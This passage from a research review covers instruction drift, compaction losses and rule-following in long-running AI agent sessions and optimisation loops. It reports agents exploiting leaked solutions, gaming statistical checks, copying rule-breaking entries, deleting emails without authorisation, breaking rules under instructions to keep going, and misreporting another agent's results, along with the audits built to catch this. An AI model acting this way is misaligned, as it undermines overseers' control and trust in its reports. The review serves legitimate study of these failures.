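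ContextEcho includes a test of obedience in which the model had to respond to the session text with a single command, without an introduction or formatting. The four Anthropic models in this test broke the format more often after the real session than after filler. Models from other developers mostly kept to it, though several wrote much longer answers, in some cases at least ten times as long. Newer models often did almost perfectly on strict formats. Because the instruction came right before the answer, the test shows that a long session can make a model less likely to follow a new instruction, but not whether the model would still follow one given at the start of the session.

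A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. It also improved adherence to other output formats by 8 percentage points, but a neutral exchange with the same structure produced the same improvement, so the interruption may have helped as much as the reminder's content.

### Sessions that never reset

An agent could keep the same manner over a long session and still get worse at its tasks. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a row without clearing the conversation or the agents' own files. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, one with personal assistant tasks on a simulated phone and one with software issues from GitHub. They compared the results with those for the same tasks in fresh sessions. They measured whether the agents completed the tasks, not whether they followed standing rules.

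The average results of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of those in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell by 5.9 points. Consistency fell in more of the models. On the software issues, GPT-5.4's average success rate fell by 0.2 points, but the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. A precision rule has to hold in every round, so consistency matters more than the average.

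All three models also put in less effort, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task. On the assistant tasks, this began with the second task, long before the context window filled up. Some of the savings were sensible, since an agent that already knows a codebase doesn't need to explore it again. But agents also carried over assumptions without checking them. In one session, an agent wrote a script to fetch contacts and made it stop at 130 records. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the same limit. Runs succeeded 77.2% of the time when their scripts had a fixed limit, compared with 86.7% when their scripts checked whether they had fetched everything.

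In a tuning session, an agent could write a script in round 3 that multiplies the old values by 1.25 to generate new ones. The script would turn 0.03 into 0.0375, which breaks the value reading, and it would do so again in later rounds without any new decision by the agent. A script that enforced the rule would also carry over to later rounds, which is a good reason to have the agent write one at the start.

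Agents can also carry shortcuts from one task to the next. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration error left the correct solutions in the repository's hidden history. Agents found them during the early tasks and reached 100% success by the third. With fresh sessions, no agent used this shortcut, because each reset erased what the agent had learned. An agent that finds in round 20 that a forbidden edit improves the score could use that knowledge in the remaining 80 rounds.

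The models did worse with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. They kept much more of the raw history, and on the software issues they scored below their fresh-session results by 4.3 points (GPT-5.4), 7.1 points (Opus 4.6) and 15.1 points (DeepSeek). Very frequent compaction also lowered accuracy. With a 32,000-token window on the assistant tasks, it fell by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions.

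Training in long sessions can reduce the problem. Muse Glimmer-30B, a small model, scored 20.2 points lower on the software issues in one long session than in fresh ones. Further training on isolated tasks left the gap at 21.9 points. Training on the same tasks inside long sessions cut it to 6.0 points, although none of the tasks involved software. The retrained model ran tests in 2.7 turns per task during long sessions, up from about 1.1, so it had apparently learned to keep checking its work.

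### Where the results conflict

The studies disagree most about the effect of session length. In the trading simulation, recent models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, while every model in MTAC-IFBench got worse within ten turns. The number of rules could explain much of this difference, because a trading agent has one goal and a coding agent has about 13 rules per turn. The Claude Opus results fit this explanation: Opus 4.5 maintained its performance in longer OctoBench tasks, where few new rules arrive along the way, whereas Opus 4.6 declined in MTAC-IFBench, where users keep adding and changing rules. But the models and tasks differ, so this explanation is only plausible.

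The results also differ in timing. *ContextEcho* found its shift at the first checkpoint, while some BioBlue runs went wrong only after dozens of steps. But that checkpoint came a tenth of the way through the session, or roughly 250 user turns in the longest one, which is more than a whole BioBlue run of 100 rounds. In a test with more closely spaced checkpoints early in one session, some models shifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps.

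Compaction did not change the assistant's manner, but the amount of history kept affected how well agents worked. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Neither study tested whether a summary preserved the exact wording of a rule. Losing that wording is the main risk for a digit rule that the user typed only once.

Inherited text has the strongest experimental support, because Menon and colleagues tested the same models with and without a drifted record. Coding experiments can isolate its effect in a similar way. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) compares an agent that continues in its own workspace with one that starts the same round from a correct version of the project, but it scores whether the code works, not whether the agent obeyed a rule. To test a digit rule, researchers could start some agents at round 50 with a clean file and log, and others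 with a log full of edits that had broken the rule and improved the score. If only the agents with the bad log broke the rule, cleaning the log would help more than shortening the session.

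## Records of real optimisation runs

The fullest records of agents running optimisation loops for days under written rules come from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Its optimiser track fixes the design of a small language model (124 million parameters) and its training data. Contestants try to reduce the model's validation loss to 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. They may change only the optimiser (the procedure that uses the model's errors to update its weights), its settings and the initial weights. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk on Prime Intellect's experiments, Bakouch (2026) says one try takes 15 to 20 minutes.

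No published run, in this contest or elsewhere, appears to have included a rule about significant digits, so the records can't show how often agents follow one. They do show agents departing from other standing instructions, and which values agents choose when nothing limits precision.

### Two agents and four versions of the rules

In May 2026, Prime Intellect ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, against a human record of 2,990. Claude got the better result with far fewer training runs. Prime Intellect's archive, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, holds 10,428 runs, of which Codex made 8,224 and Claude 2,204.

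The written rules went through four versions:

- v1, in which each agent searched on its own and later wrote down its best ideas for the other
- a novelty version, in which every idea had to pass a check that it was new
- v2, with tidier files and the results of the earlier versions to start from
- v3, which also started from newer human records

The novelty rule badly hurt performance, and neither agent improved on the baseline in 335 runs under it. Prime Intellect does not report how many of the ideas were really new, so the result shows how the rule affected the objective but not how well the agents followed it.

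People also stepped in about 100 times. Usually they only checked what an agent was doing, but sometimes they corrected agents that had broken the speedrun's rules or spent too long on one method. Without a count of the corrections, nobody can tell how often the agents broke a rule, or how often they would have if left alone.

### Instructions that the agents did not follow

The rules required both agents to keep working without asking for input, but Claude repeatedly stopped. In v1 it spent about 22 hours idle after stopping on its own. Bakouch recalls that it stopped every nine or ten hours and was idle for about a third of the time.

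Between hours 43 and 45, Claude declared four times that the search was over, with notes such as "every marginal lever exhausted", and each time resumed within about four minutes. In one log entry, it gave the user's mandate as its reason for going on. At hour 47, Claude stopped again and waited two and a half hours until a person told it to continue.

It is unlikely that Claude stopped because the instruction had been lost from its context. Claude mentioned the instruction in its log shortly before the final stop, and according to Bakouch, its context was compacted far less often than that of Codex, which almost never stopped. The wording was also possible to follow, since Codex worked from the same files in v1, nearly all of which Claude had written. It seems more likely that Claude had concluded that nothing was left to try and gave that conclusion more weight than the instruction.

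Claude had wrongly concluded that it should stop. After one restart, it looked up newly published work and found a method called Contra-Muon, which became part of its best recipe. An agent that has run out of edits that a digit rule permits could also stop too early instead of breaking the rule.

Both agents also missed an instruction to keep improving on each new record. It was in the rules file from the start, but they treated the task as beating the 3,500-step baseline until someone clarified the goal. Prime Intellect counts that clarification among the early interventions that mattered most. The archive's summary of v1 is "Beat the Muon baseline at 3500 steps", so the agents may have taken a specific number as the goal and overlooked the more general instruction. A model told to "get the error below 2%, and use one significant digit throughout" might similarly overlook the instruction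 about digits.

An agent can also apply a restriction that nobody gave it. Prime Intellect had a Claude agent report on progress, and the agent listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. It left out the better run because Codex had not committed it (saved it to the project's history), although the same report included uncommitted runs by Claude. Anyone using such reports to check a digit rule would need to know which edits the reporting agent had looked at.

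### A stricter setup with 18 models

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs of the same contest with 18 models. The longest run lasted more than eight days. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps under the study's stricter test. By then, the human record was 2,600 steps.

Each agent received a rulebook, program.md, and a short message telling it to follow the rulebook exactly and never stop. The harness resent the message whenever an agent got stuck. The rulebook covers what agents may edit, what counts as a record and how to use the machine. Prime Intellect's account of the rulebook mentions no limit on numeric precision, and one agent trained a model with nine-digit coefficients, so the harness evidently did not enforce one.

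To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and pass a verification script that it could not edit. Prime Intellect added these safeguards because agents in earlier experiments had chosen sample sizes that helped them pass the statistical test and had cut runs short. A separate model audited every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports, after which the researchers switched it off. Stronger models were introduced at the same time as the stricter harness, so it is unclear which of them explains why the audits found no cheating.

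The table gives results for some of the models, taken from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The last column shows the share of each run's total improvement on 3,290 steps that came in the first 24 hours.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Share in first 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 66% |
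| Kimi K3, Prime Agent harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 46% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code harness | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 100% |

Two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours. That is more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point, so the order of neighbouring models is weak evidence of which is better. The final results also favour models with several attempts, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one.

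Strong runs differed from weak ones mostly in how the agents handled noise. The rulebook's estimate of the random variation between runs was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Weaker models often dropped an idea after a single bad run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful method this way.

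### Thresholds against lucky records

The August script required the eight runs to have a mean loss below 3.27859, a little under the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand. If the losses follow a normal distribution, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs.

Other contests have similar requirements. The main nanoGPT speedrun, which measures training time instead of steps, requires enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss is at most 3.28, according to the rules in *modded nanogpt*. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI's contest for training small models, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, also at p < 0.01. Entries that only made the software faster did not need statistical evidence, according to the contest's submission guide, *record submissions*.

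These thresholds guard against false claims much better when an agent makes one claim than when it makes many. If an agent submitted 100 recipes whose true mean loss was exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one would pass a one-in-a-thousand test is about 10%. The tests also account only for random variation between seeds, while a digit rule is meant to limit the effect of chance in the validation sample, so a contest could sensibly use both.

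A numeric rule can also be written incorrectly. *Leaderboard*, the results page of another group of agents working on the optimiser track, requires a single run to score below 3.275. For n runs with mean loss μ, it gives the condition (3.28 − μ) / √n < 0.005. An agent that applied this formula literally would report a mean of 3.29 as a record and reject a single run at 3.27. The single-run rule suggests that the intended condition was (3.28 − μ) × √n > 0.005.

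Forbidden methods can spread even when organisers check the entries. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that some submissions outside the rules produced unusually strong scores, and that other agents then copied their ideas and broke the rules in the same way. With more than 2,000 submissions, OpenAI could not inspect each one by hand, so it built a Codex-based tool to flag entries for human review. The post doesn't count the copied violations, but it gives a real case of what the trading simulation showed under controlled conditions, that agents pick up violations from the records they read.

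### How the extra digits get in

With no limit on precision, the constants in the optimiser track gained digits as the step count fell. The first two rows below are human recipes listed in *Leaderboard*, both using the Muon optimiser. The third is Claude's best recipe from May.

| Recipe | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, earlier settings | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3,600 |
| Human, baseline | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 3,500 |
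| Claude, v3 | 0.0375 | 0.025 | 2,930 |

The value 0.0375 is exactly 1.5 times the baseline's 0.025. The baseline's two values are each 1.25 times the earlier ones, and Claude's weight decay is twice the baseline's. Scaling constants by simple factors adds digits even if nobody compares 0.0375 with 0.0374, so the digits in 0.0375 don't show that the search was very fine.

Other constants also have more digits in later versions. Prime Intellect's summaries of Claude's recipes include a scale of 0.7 in v1 and a multiplier of 0.6 in v2. In v3, only three of the eight constants listed, excluding step counts, have one significant digit, and the longest is 0.3825. Codex went from 0.62 in v2 to values such as 0.125, 0.395 and 0.3825 in v3. The summaries of the early recipes name few constants, so fuller reporting may explain some of the increase.

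Both agents ended with 0.3825 for the same setting, a lower limit on the size of updates relative to the weights. Two agents are unlikely to arrive at the same four-digit number independently, and v3 started from earlier results and published human recipes, so at least one of them probably inherited the value. The agents had also accumulated components as well as digits, and the record improved by about 20 steps when the researchers had Claude remove components one at a time and retune some settings.

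Agents don't always drift towards finer numbers. In the August traces, one agent that hadn't been asked for round numbers compared weight decays of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, running each twice. Every move between those values satisfies both readings of the rule.

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) allows a more direct comparison with an ordinary search program. Claude Opus 4.6 and Optuna, a widely used search tool, each tuned the same eight settings for training a small language model to classify the sentiment of sentences. The table shows three of the settings.

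| Setting | Starting value | Claude, three runs | Optuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 to 0.0003 | 0.00033 |
| Dropout | 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.18 |

The study measured no disadvantage from Claude's rounder values. Claude averaged 92.4% accuracy on test data, compared with 92.2% for Optuna, and used about half as many training runs. But on an image task, two of Claude's three runs settled on a learning rate of 0.0015 and a weight decay of 0.015, which both have two significant digits and so break the value reading. An agent will therefore keep to one digit by habit only some of the time.

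### Kimi K3's nine-digit coefficients

The most extreme precision in these records comes from Kimi K3, which was trying to improve part of Muon. Muon treats each update as a matrix and pushes its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches in different directions, towards 1. It does this by applying a polynomial several times to each singular value x:

p(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵

The standard coefficients are 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. In Kimi's simulation, applying the polynomial with these coefficients six times left the singular values between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi then wrote a program to search for coefficients that minimised the largest distance of any singular value from 1. The program found 2.36300666, −2.16783602 and 0.8056535, which brought all the simulated values to between 0.9991 and 1.0009.

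Training was slightly worse with the optimised polynomial, which gave a loss of 3.28895, than with the standard one, which gave 3.28684. Prime Intellect prints the coefficients in one extract from the traces and the two losses in another, but the coefficients are almost certainly those of the optimised polynomial in that comparison. Both extracts contain the same search code, and applying the printed coefficients six times to 0.02, the smallest value in the simulation, gives 1.0009, which is the top of the range reported for the polynomial that trained worse.

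The coefficients' digits after the third significant figure had almost no effect on what the optimiser did. Rounding the coefficients to 2.36, −2.17 and 0.806 would still bring every simulated value to within about 0.006 of 1. Training uses a low-precision number format, in which even the unrounded coefficients left values up to 0.016 away from 1.

Kimi had changed the target. Its search rewarded singular values close to 1, but training apparently didn't benefit from getting them closer. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result with the standard polynomial. When it applied the polynomial six times instead of five, the loss rose by 0.00282.

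The difference in loss may be due to chance. Kimi's function for launching a test trained the model once by default. With a standard deviation of 0.0013 per run, two single runs of the same recipe on different seeds would differ by 0.0021 or more about a quarter of the time. Using the same seed would make the comparison much more precise, since most of the random variation comes from the seed.

Under the value reading, Kimi would have had to use 2, −2 and 0.8. With these coefficients, the simulated values fall between 0.81 and 0.85, which makes them much more even than under the standard polynomial but smaller overall. A higher learning rate could compensate for the smaller values. A one-digit rule might have done very little harm for Kimi's purpose, but nobody has trained a model this way.

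### When in a run the gains come

Li's study also recorded how much each round of the loop contributed, on four tasks with three runs each.

In every task, the first round produced most of the improvement. On the sentiment task, the first round raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points. The second round added 0.3 to 0.5 points, and later rounds added nothing. With 1,000 validation examples, the second round's gain is three to five more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Li warns that three runs per condition can't establish differences smaller than about half a point.

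Li also tried a loop that sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end, but it did no better. On a task with 12 settings, its score was within 0.0001 of the simple loop's, and it needed about twice as many evaluations. This is a strong reason for an agent that tunes a short list of constants to stop early.

In the speedrun, by contrast, Fable 5 made half of its improvement after the first day, and Opus 4.8 made 60% of its own. Once single changes had stopped helping, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

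The results probably differ because speedrun agents can rewrite the optimiser, whereas Li's agents had between 8 and 16 settings to tune in three of the four tasks. New components keep creating room for improvement. Human progress on the main speedrun followed a similar course. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributes roughly 21x of a 31x speed-up to contributions that needed no deep idea, such as adopting a newly released software library. Deeper ideas still came late, including a new attention mechanism in record 58.

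How much a digit rule limits improvement therefore depends on what else the agent may change. If the file contains only ten constants, most of the gain should come from a few large early moves. One significant digit is enough for those moves under the value reading, but the edit reading can block them. In the sentiment task, Claude raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to at least 0.0002 over two rounds. The edit reading would have capped it at 0.00009.

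### The missing comparison

*Leaderboard* is one of the two records that come closest to a loop with an explicit numeric rule. It requires agents to report the loss to three decimal places, but this rule does not limit the constants. The page lists only the three human baselines, so it does not show whether agents complied.

The other is a ten-round experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Smith describes in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*. The agent had to make a file compression program produce smaller files. A script checked that each file was unchanged after decompression and that compression and decompression each took at most 300 seconds. Compression kept improving, but Smith concluded that the time limit had been far too loose to influence the agent. Smith also cleared the context before every round, so the experiment could not have shown instruction drift.

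None of these records includes comparison runs with the same model, starting file and harness but without the rule under study. The extra digits in Claude's recipe appeared alongside new optimiser components, better human recipes to start from and dozens of other changes, so we can't tell from the recipe whether 0.0375 was any better than 0.04. Published recipes are also only the winners, which leaves out the runs in which fine tuning achieved nothing.

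The August figures give a rough idea of how large a proper trial would need to be. If two runs of the same model differ by 54 steps on average, the standard deviation between runs is about 48 steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a digit rule worsens results by 50 steps, researchers would need about 15 day-long runs with the rule and 15 without it. To detect a 20-step effect, they would need about 90 runs with the rule and 90 without it. Few groups could afford the larger trial, since each run would use a machine with eight high-end GPUs.

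Measuring adherence would take far fewer runs, because a single run contains hundreds of edits and each one either follows the rule or breaks it. Prime Intellect has published the scripts and logs of its May runs, which had no such rule, so anyone could count how many of those edits would have passed under each reading of it. That count would show how much of an agent's adherence would occur without the rule.

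## Why adherence falls, and what restating the rule does

An agent may break a precision rule for several reasons, and each would leave a different pattern in the log.

| Explanation | When violations would appear | Could the agent still state the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule receives less attention | more often as text accumulates | usually |
| Compaction drops or softens the rule | suddenly, after a compaction | no, or only a weaker version |
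| The agent imitates earlier violations | more often once the log contains one | yes |
| The objective outweighs the rule | when a forbidden edit promises a better score | yes |
| The wording was ambiguous | from round 1, in the same way each time | yes, word for word |

No published study appears to compare all five, and none of the experiments below used a digit rule. A few used numeric limits, such as a maximum number of words. Most of the others used formatting rules, prohibitions or tasks with no standing rule.

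### Less attention to the rule

For each token a language model generates, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens in its context. Each head's weights add up to 1. If every token had the same weight, a 50-token rule would get 5% of the attention in a session of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in a session of 100,000. Trained models weight tokens very unevenly, but the rule's share may still shrink as the session gets longer.

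In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in models that are now obsolete. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. Within eight rounds, the copy under test followed its own prompt much less and had begun to follow the other copy's. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues point out that this shows only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together.

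They also tried to raise the system prompt's share of the attention directly. Their method replaces this share, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This improved adherence but somewhat lowered the model's general knowledge scores. Repeating the system prompt worked better in later turns, though it used up context. Of the two methods, users of commercial models can only repeat the system prompt, since they have no access to the attention weights.

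Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the cause more directly in small open models by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same text and measuring how far its internal states differed. The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. With α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Increasing the models' attention to an instruction improved adherence but also made them echo it. In conversations with several turns, the improvement was only a trend.

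Distance from the rule can't fully explain why adherence falls. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models debug a web application under eight formatting rules, which they read in one file at turn 2. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time, although that rule was just as far back.

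Gamage considers attention the main cause but suggests that copying also contributes. The incident number appears in every earlier reply, so the model can copy it, whereas an avoided bullet point leaves nothing to copy. But not all prohibitions faded. At turn 25, Mistral still followed bans on the first person and the word "however" in at least 97% of runs, and Gemma 4 31B followed every rule throughout.

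If copying matters, the agent may keep to one reading of the digit rule for longer than the other. Under the value reading, every permitted edit leaves a one-digit constant in the file as an example to copy, but an edit permitted under the edit reading can leave a value such as 0.0475, which does not show that the agent preserved the last two digits.

### Drift towards a stable level

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off instead of growing without end. They compare the tested model with a reference model that keeps to the goal. At turn t, given the conversation so far, the tested model assigns a probability qₜ(y) to each possible continuation y, and the reference model assigns pₜ(y). The drift at that turn is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

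Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) × ln( qₜ(y) / pₜ(y) )

The sum runs over all continuations, and Dₜ is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every continuation. Suppose there are only two continuations, a learning rate with one significant digit and a learning rate with more. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tested model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, then Dₜ = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

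Drift then changes from turn to turn as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here gₜ(Dₜ) is the systematic change, which depends on the current drift. The term ηₜ is random noise of at most ε in either direction, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder, which is zero when there is none. Dongre and colleagues assume that gₜ reduces drift when it is high, so drift settles around a stable level D*, where the expected change is zero. If gₜ were a positive constant, drift would grow forever.

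For example, let g(D) = 2 − 0.5D, with no noise. Starting from 0, drift rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4. A reminder with δ = 1 at every turn lowers the stable level from 4 to 2. A single reminder lowers the next three values by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so its effect soon fades.

With noise but no reminders, the distance from the stable level satisfies

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + ε / (1 − λ)

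where D₀ is the drift at the start and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that remains after each turn. In the example λ is 0.5, so noise of up to 0.5 eventually keeps drift within 1 of its stable level. This follows from the assumption that something pulls drift back, so it takes an experiment to show whether real models behave this way.

In the main experiment, models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns in exactly three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words. The user's requests, such as one for a personal anecdote, increasingly conflicted with these rules. The reference model was GPT-4.1. Dongre and colleagues fitted the line Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, which puts the stable level of D at −a/b.

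| Model | Slope b, no reminders | Stable level, no reminders | Stable level, reminders at turns 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues say that reminders consistently lower the level of drift, but the level rose for the 70B model. The fit for the 8B model with reminders has a slope of −2.44, which under the linear formula means that drift would overshoot by more each turn and never settle.

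The negative slopes are also weak evidence of a force that pulls drift back. If every Dₜ were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The fitted slope would be about −1, and the line would explain about half of the variance. The fits for GPT-4.1 and the 70B model without reminders have almost exactly these values, each explaining 49%. A slow rise in drift, hidden by noise, would look much the same over eight turns. Canaverde and colleagues found that every model they tested lost accuracy over 50-turn conversations, even with a single rule.

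In a second test, models played airline and retail customers with fixed goals. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by only 6% to 12%. They also raised a model judge's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal, from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

Stable adherence would not be enough for a precision rule, because a model with a 95% chance of following the rule each round has only about a 0.6% chance of going 100 rounds without breaking it. A model can also phrase things differently from GPT-4.1 and still obey every rule, so divergence does not necessarily mean disobedience.

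### Rules lost in compaction

Compaction can remove the rule altogether. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

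The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75. The message to continue may have contributed to the deletions, but it was present in both groups, so the lost instruction probably accounts for most of the difference between them.

Wang and colleagues then tested several ways of compacting sessions of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the methods kept 17% of the standing instructions. Two that didn't use a language model to write a summary kept almost none. Marking an instruction as important or saying it applied for the rest of the session helped somewhat. With one of the better methods, the share kept in tool-use sessions rose from 24% to between 36% and 38%.

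Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same problem with stronger models. Their agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Although the summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

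Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A rule about how many digits to use belongs with the instructions that were dropped most often. The researchers suggest that summaries keep what an agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a constraint, even though its work will then be incorrect.

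The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not start it. Salle and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in its summary. If so, a missing rule could sometimes be a result of disobedience rather than its cause.

### Imitation of earlier mistakes

The best test of whether models imitate their own earlier errors comes from Sinha and colleagues. In their running-sum task, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. With an error-free history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm.

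Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. But *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that failed attempts in the context reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 20% across 11 models, and that the new attempts contained structurally similar errors. An optimisation loop may be closer to this second case, because the agent needs to read its earlier attempts to decide what to try next.

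These experiments measured wrong answers rather than broken rules. The trading simulation described earlier is closer to a test of rule-following, since several models that had kept to their goal drifted from it after taking over another model's bad record.

However, a model that breaks a rule once can still go back to following it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a neutral request to double-check an answer often led models to replace a violation with a compliant answer. Answers that already complied stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time. The GLM model showed the opposite pattern, keeping its violations and abandoning its compliant answers.

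An ambiguous rule can also start this process. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how a model's early misreading of a task stays in the conversation and continues to influence it, even after the user gives enough information to correct the misreading. Similarly, an agent that adopts the edit reading in round 1 might return to it after the user explains that they meant the value reading.

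### Breaking a rule that the model can state

In many short-session failures, the model can still state the rule it broke, so forgetting is a poor explanation. In DriftBench, Kruthof found that models could repeat constraints that their proposals stretched or broke. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models in conversations of up to 12 turns, each with one standing rule. After each failure, they made a copy of the conversation and asked the model there to state the rule. It did so correctly in 70 of 79 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models also stated the rule correctly in 27 of their 32.

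Zhu and Yuan then extended the conversations to 50 turns for the other six models. At turn 50, the models could state every numeric rule but followed it in only 19 of 24 cases. All five failures involved counting something in the answer, such as words, so they may have been miscounts rather than forgotten rules. A digit rule doesn't require this counting, so the result probably overstates the risk that a model will break one.

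If a model breaks a rule it can still state, compaction has not erased the rule. Reduced attention could still be the cause, because a question about the rule directs the model to that part of the text, while a request for the next edit does not. Imitation, pressure or ambiguity could also be the cause. With ambiguity, an agent can quote "change only the first significant digit" and still follow a reading that the user didn't intend. Asking for the rule after each compaction is therefore an easy way to detect lost text, but it can't distinguish between the other four explanations.

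The evidence for pressure is more direct. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compares agents with and without instructions to keep working until the task is finished. In 439 pairs of runs, the agent broke a rule only when it had those instructions. About half of these violations came before the harness had sent any message telling the agent to continue.

When the harness sent only a marker line instead of the instruction to keep going, violations did not differ significantly from those in runs without persistence in 23 of 24 comparisons. Among 91 violations in runs with such a message, the agent had taken it as permission in only four. The instruction to keep going therefore seems to be the cause. Optimisation loops often include such an instruction, as Prime Intellect's August runs did.

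### What reminders do

Restating a rule fixes many failures but not all. When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after a failure, the models recovered fully in 49 of 79 cases, partly in 18 and not at all in 12. Placing the rule before each new request recovered 62% of the lost compliance and required 13% more tokens.

In the email experiment, restating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions may have continued in those 13 because the summary could still describe the task as deleting emails. Someone who restates a digit rule after compaction should also check that the summary doesn't include an instruction to fine-tune the constants.

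A reminder also has to be current. In some of Zhu and Yuan's tests, the user changed the rule partway through. Reminders with the old wording led models to enforce the old rule in 74.3% of cases, and updating the reminder reduced this to zero. A user who relaxes the limit from one digit to two at round 40 therefore needs to update every copy of the rule.

Letting a small model write its own reminder may be risky. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B followed 89% of the active rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. When instructed in the system prompt to write out the current rules before each answer, it followed them less well. Its lists matched the real rules only 0.3% of the time. A harness can avoid this problem by inserting the user's exact words.

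Reminders have more mixed results when adherence may have fallen for some reason other than the loss of the rule's text. Checkpoints in DriftBench helped some models and not others, and in ContextEcho a neutral interruption improved adherence to output formats as much as a reminder did. An ambiguous rule needs examples, because repeating the same words gives the agent no new information.

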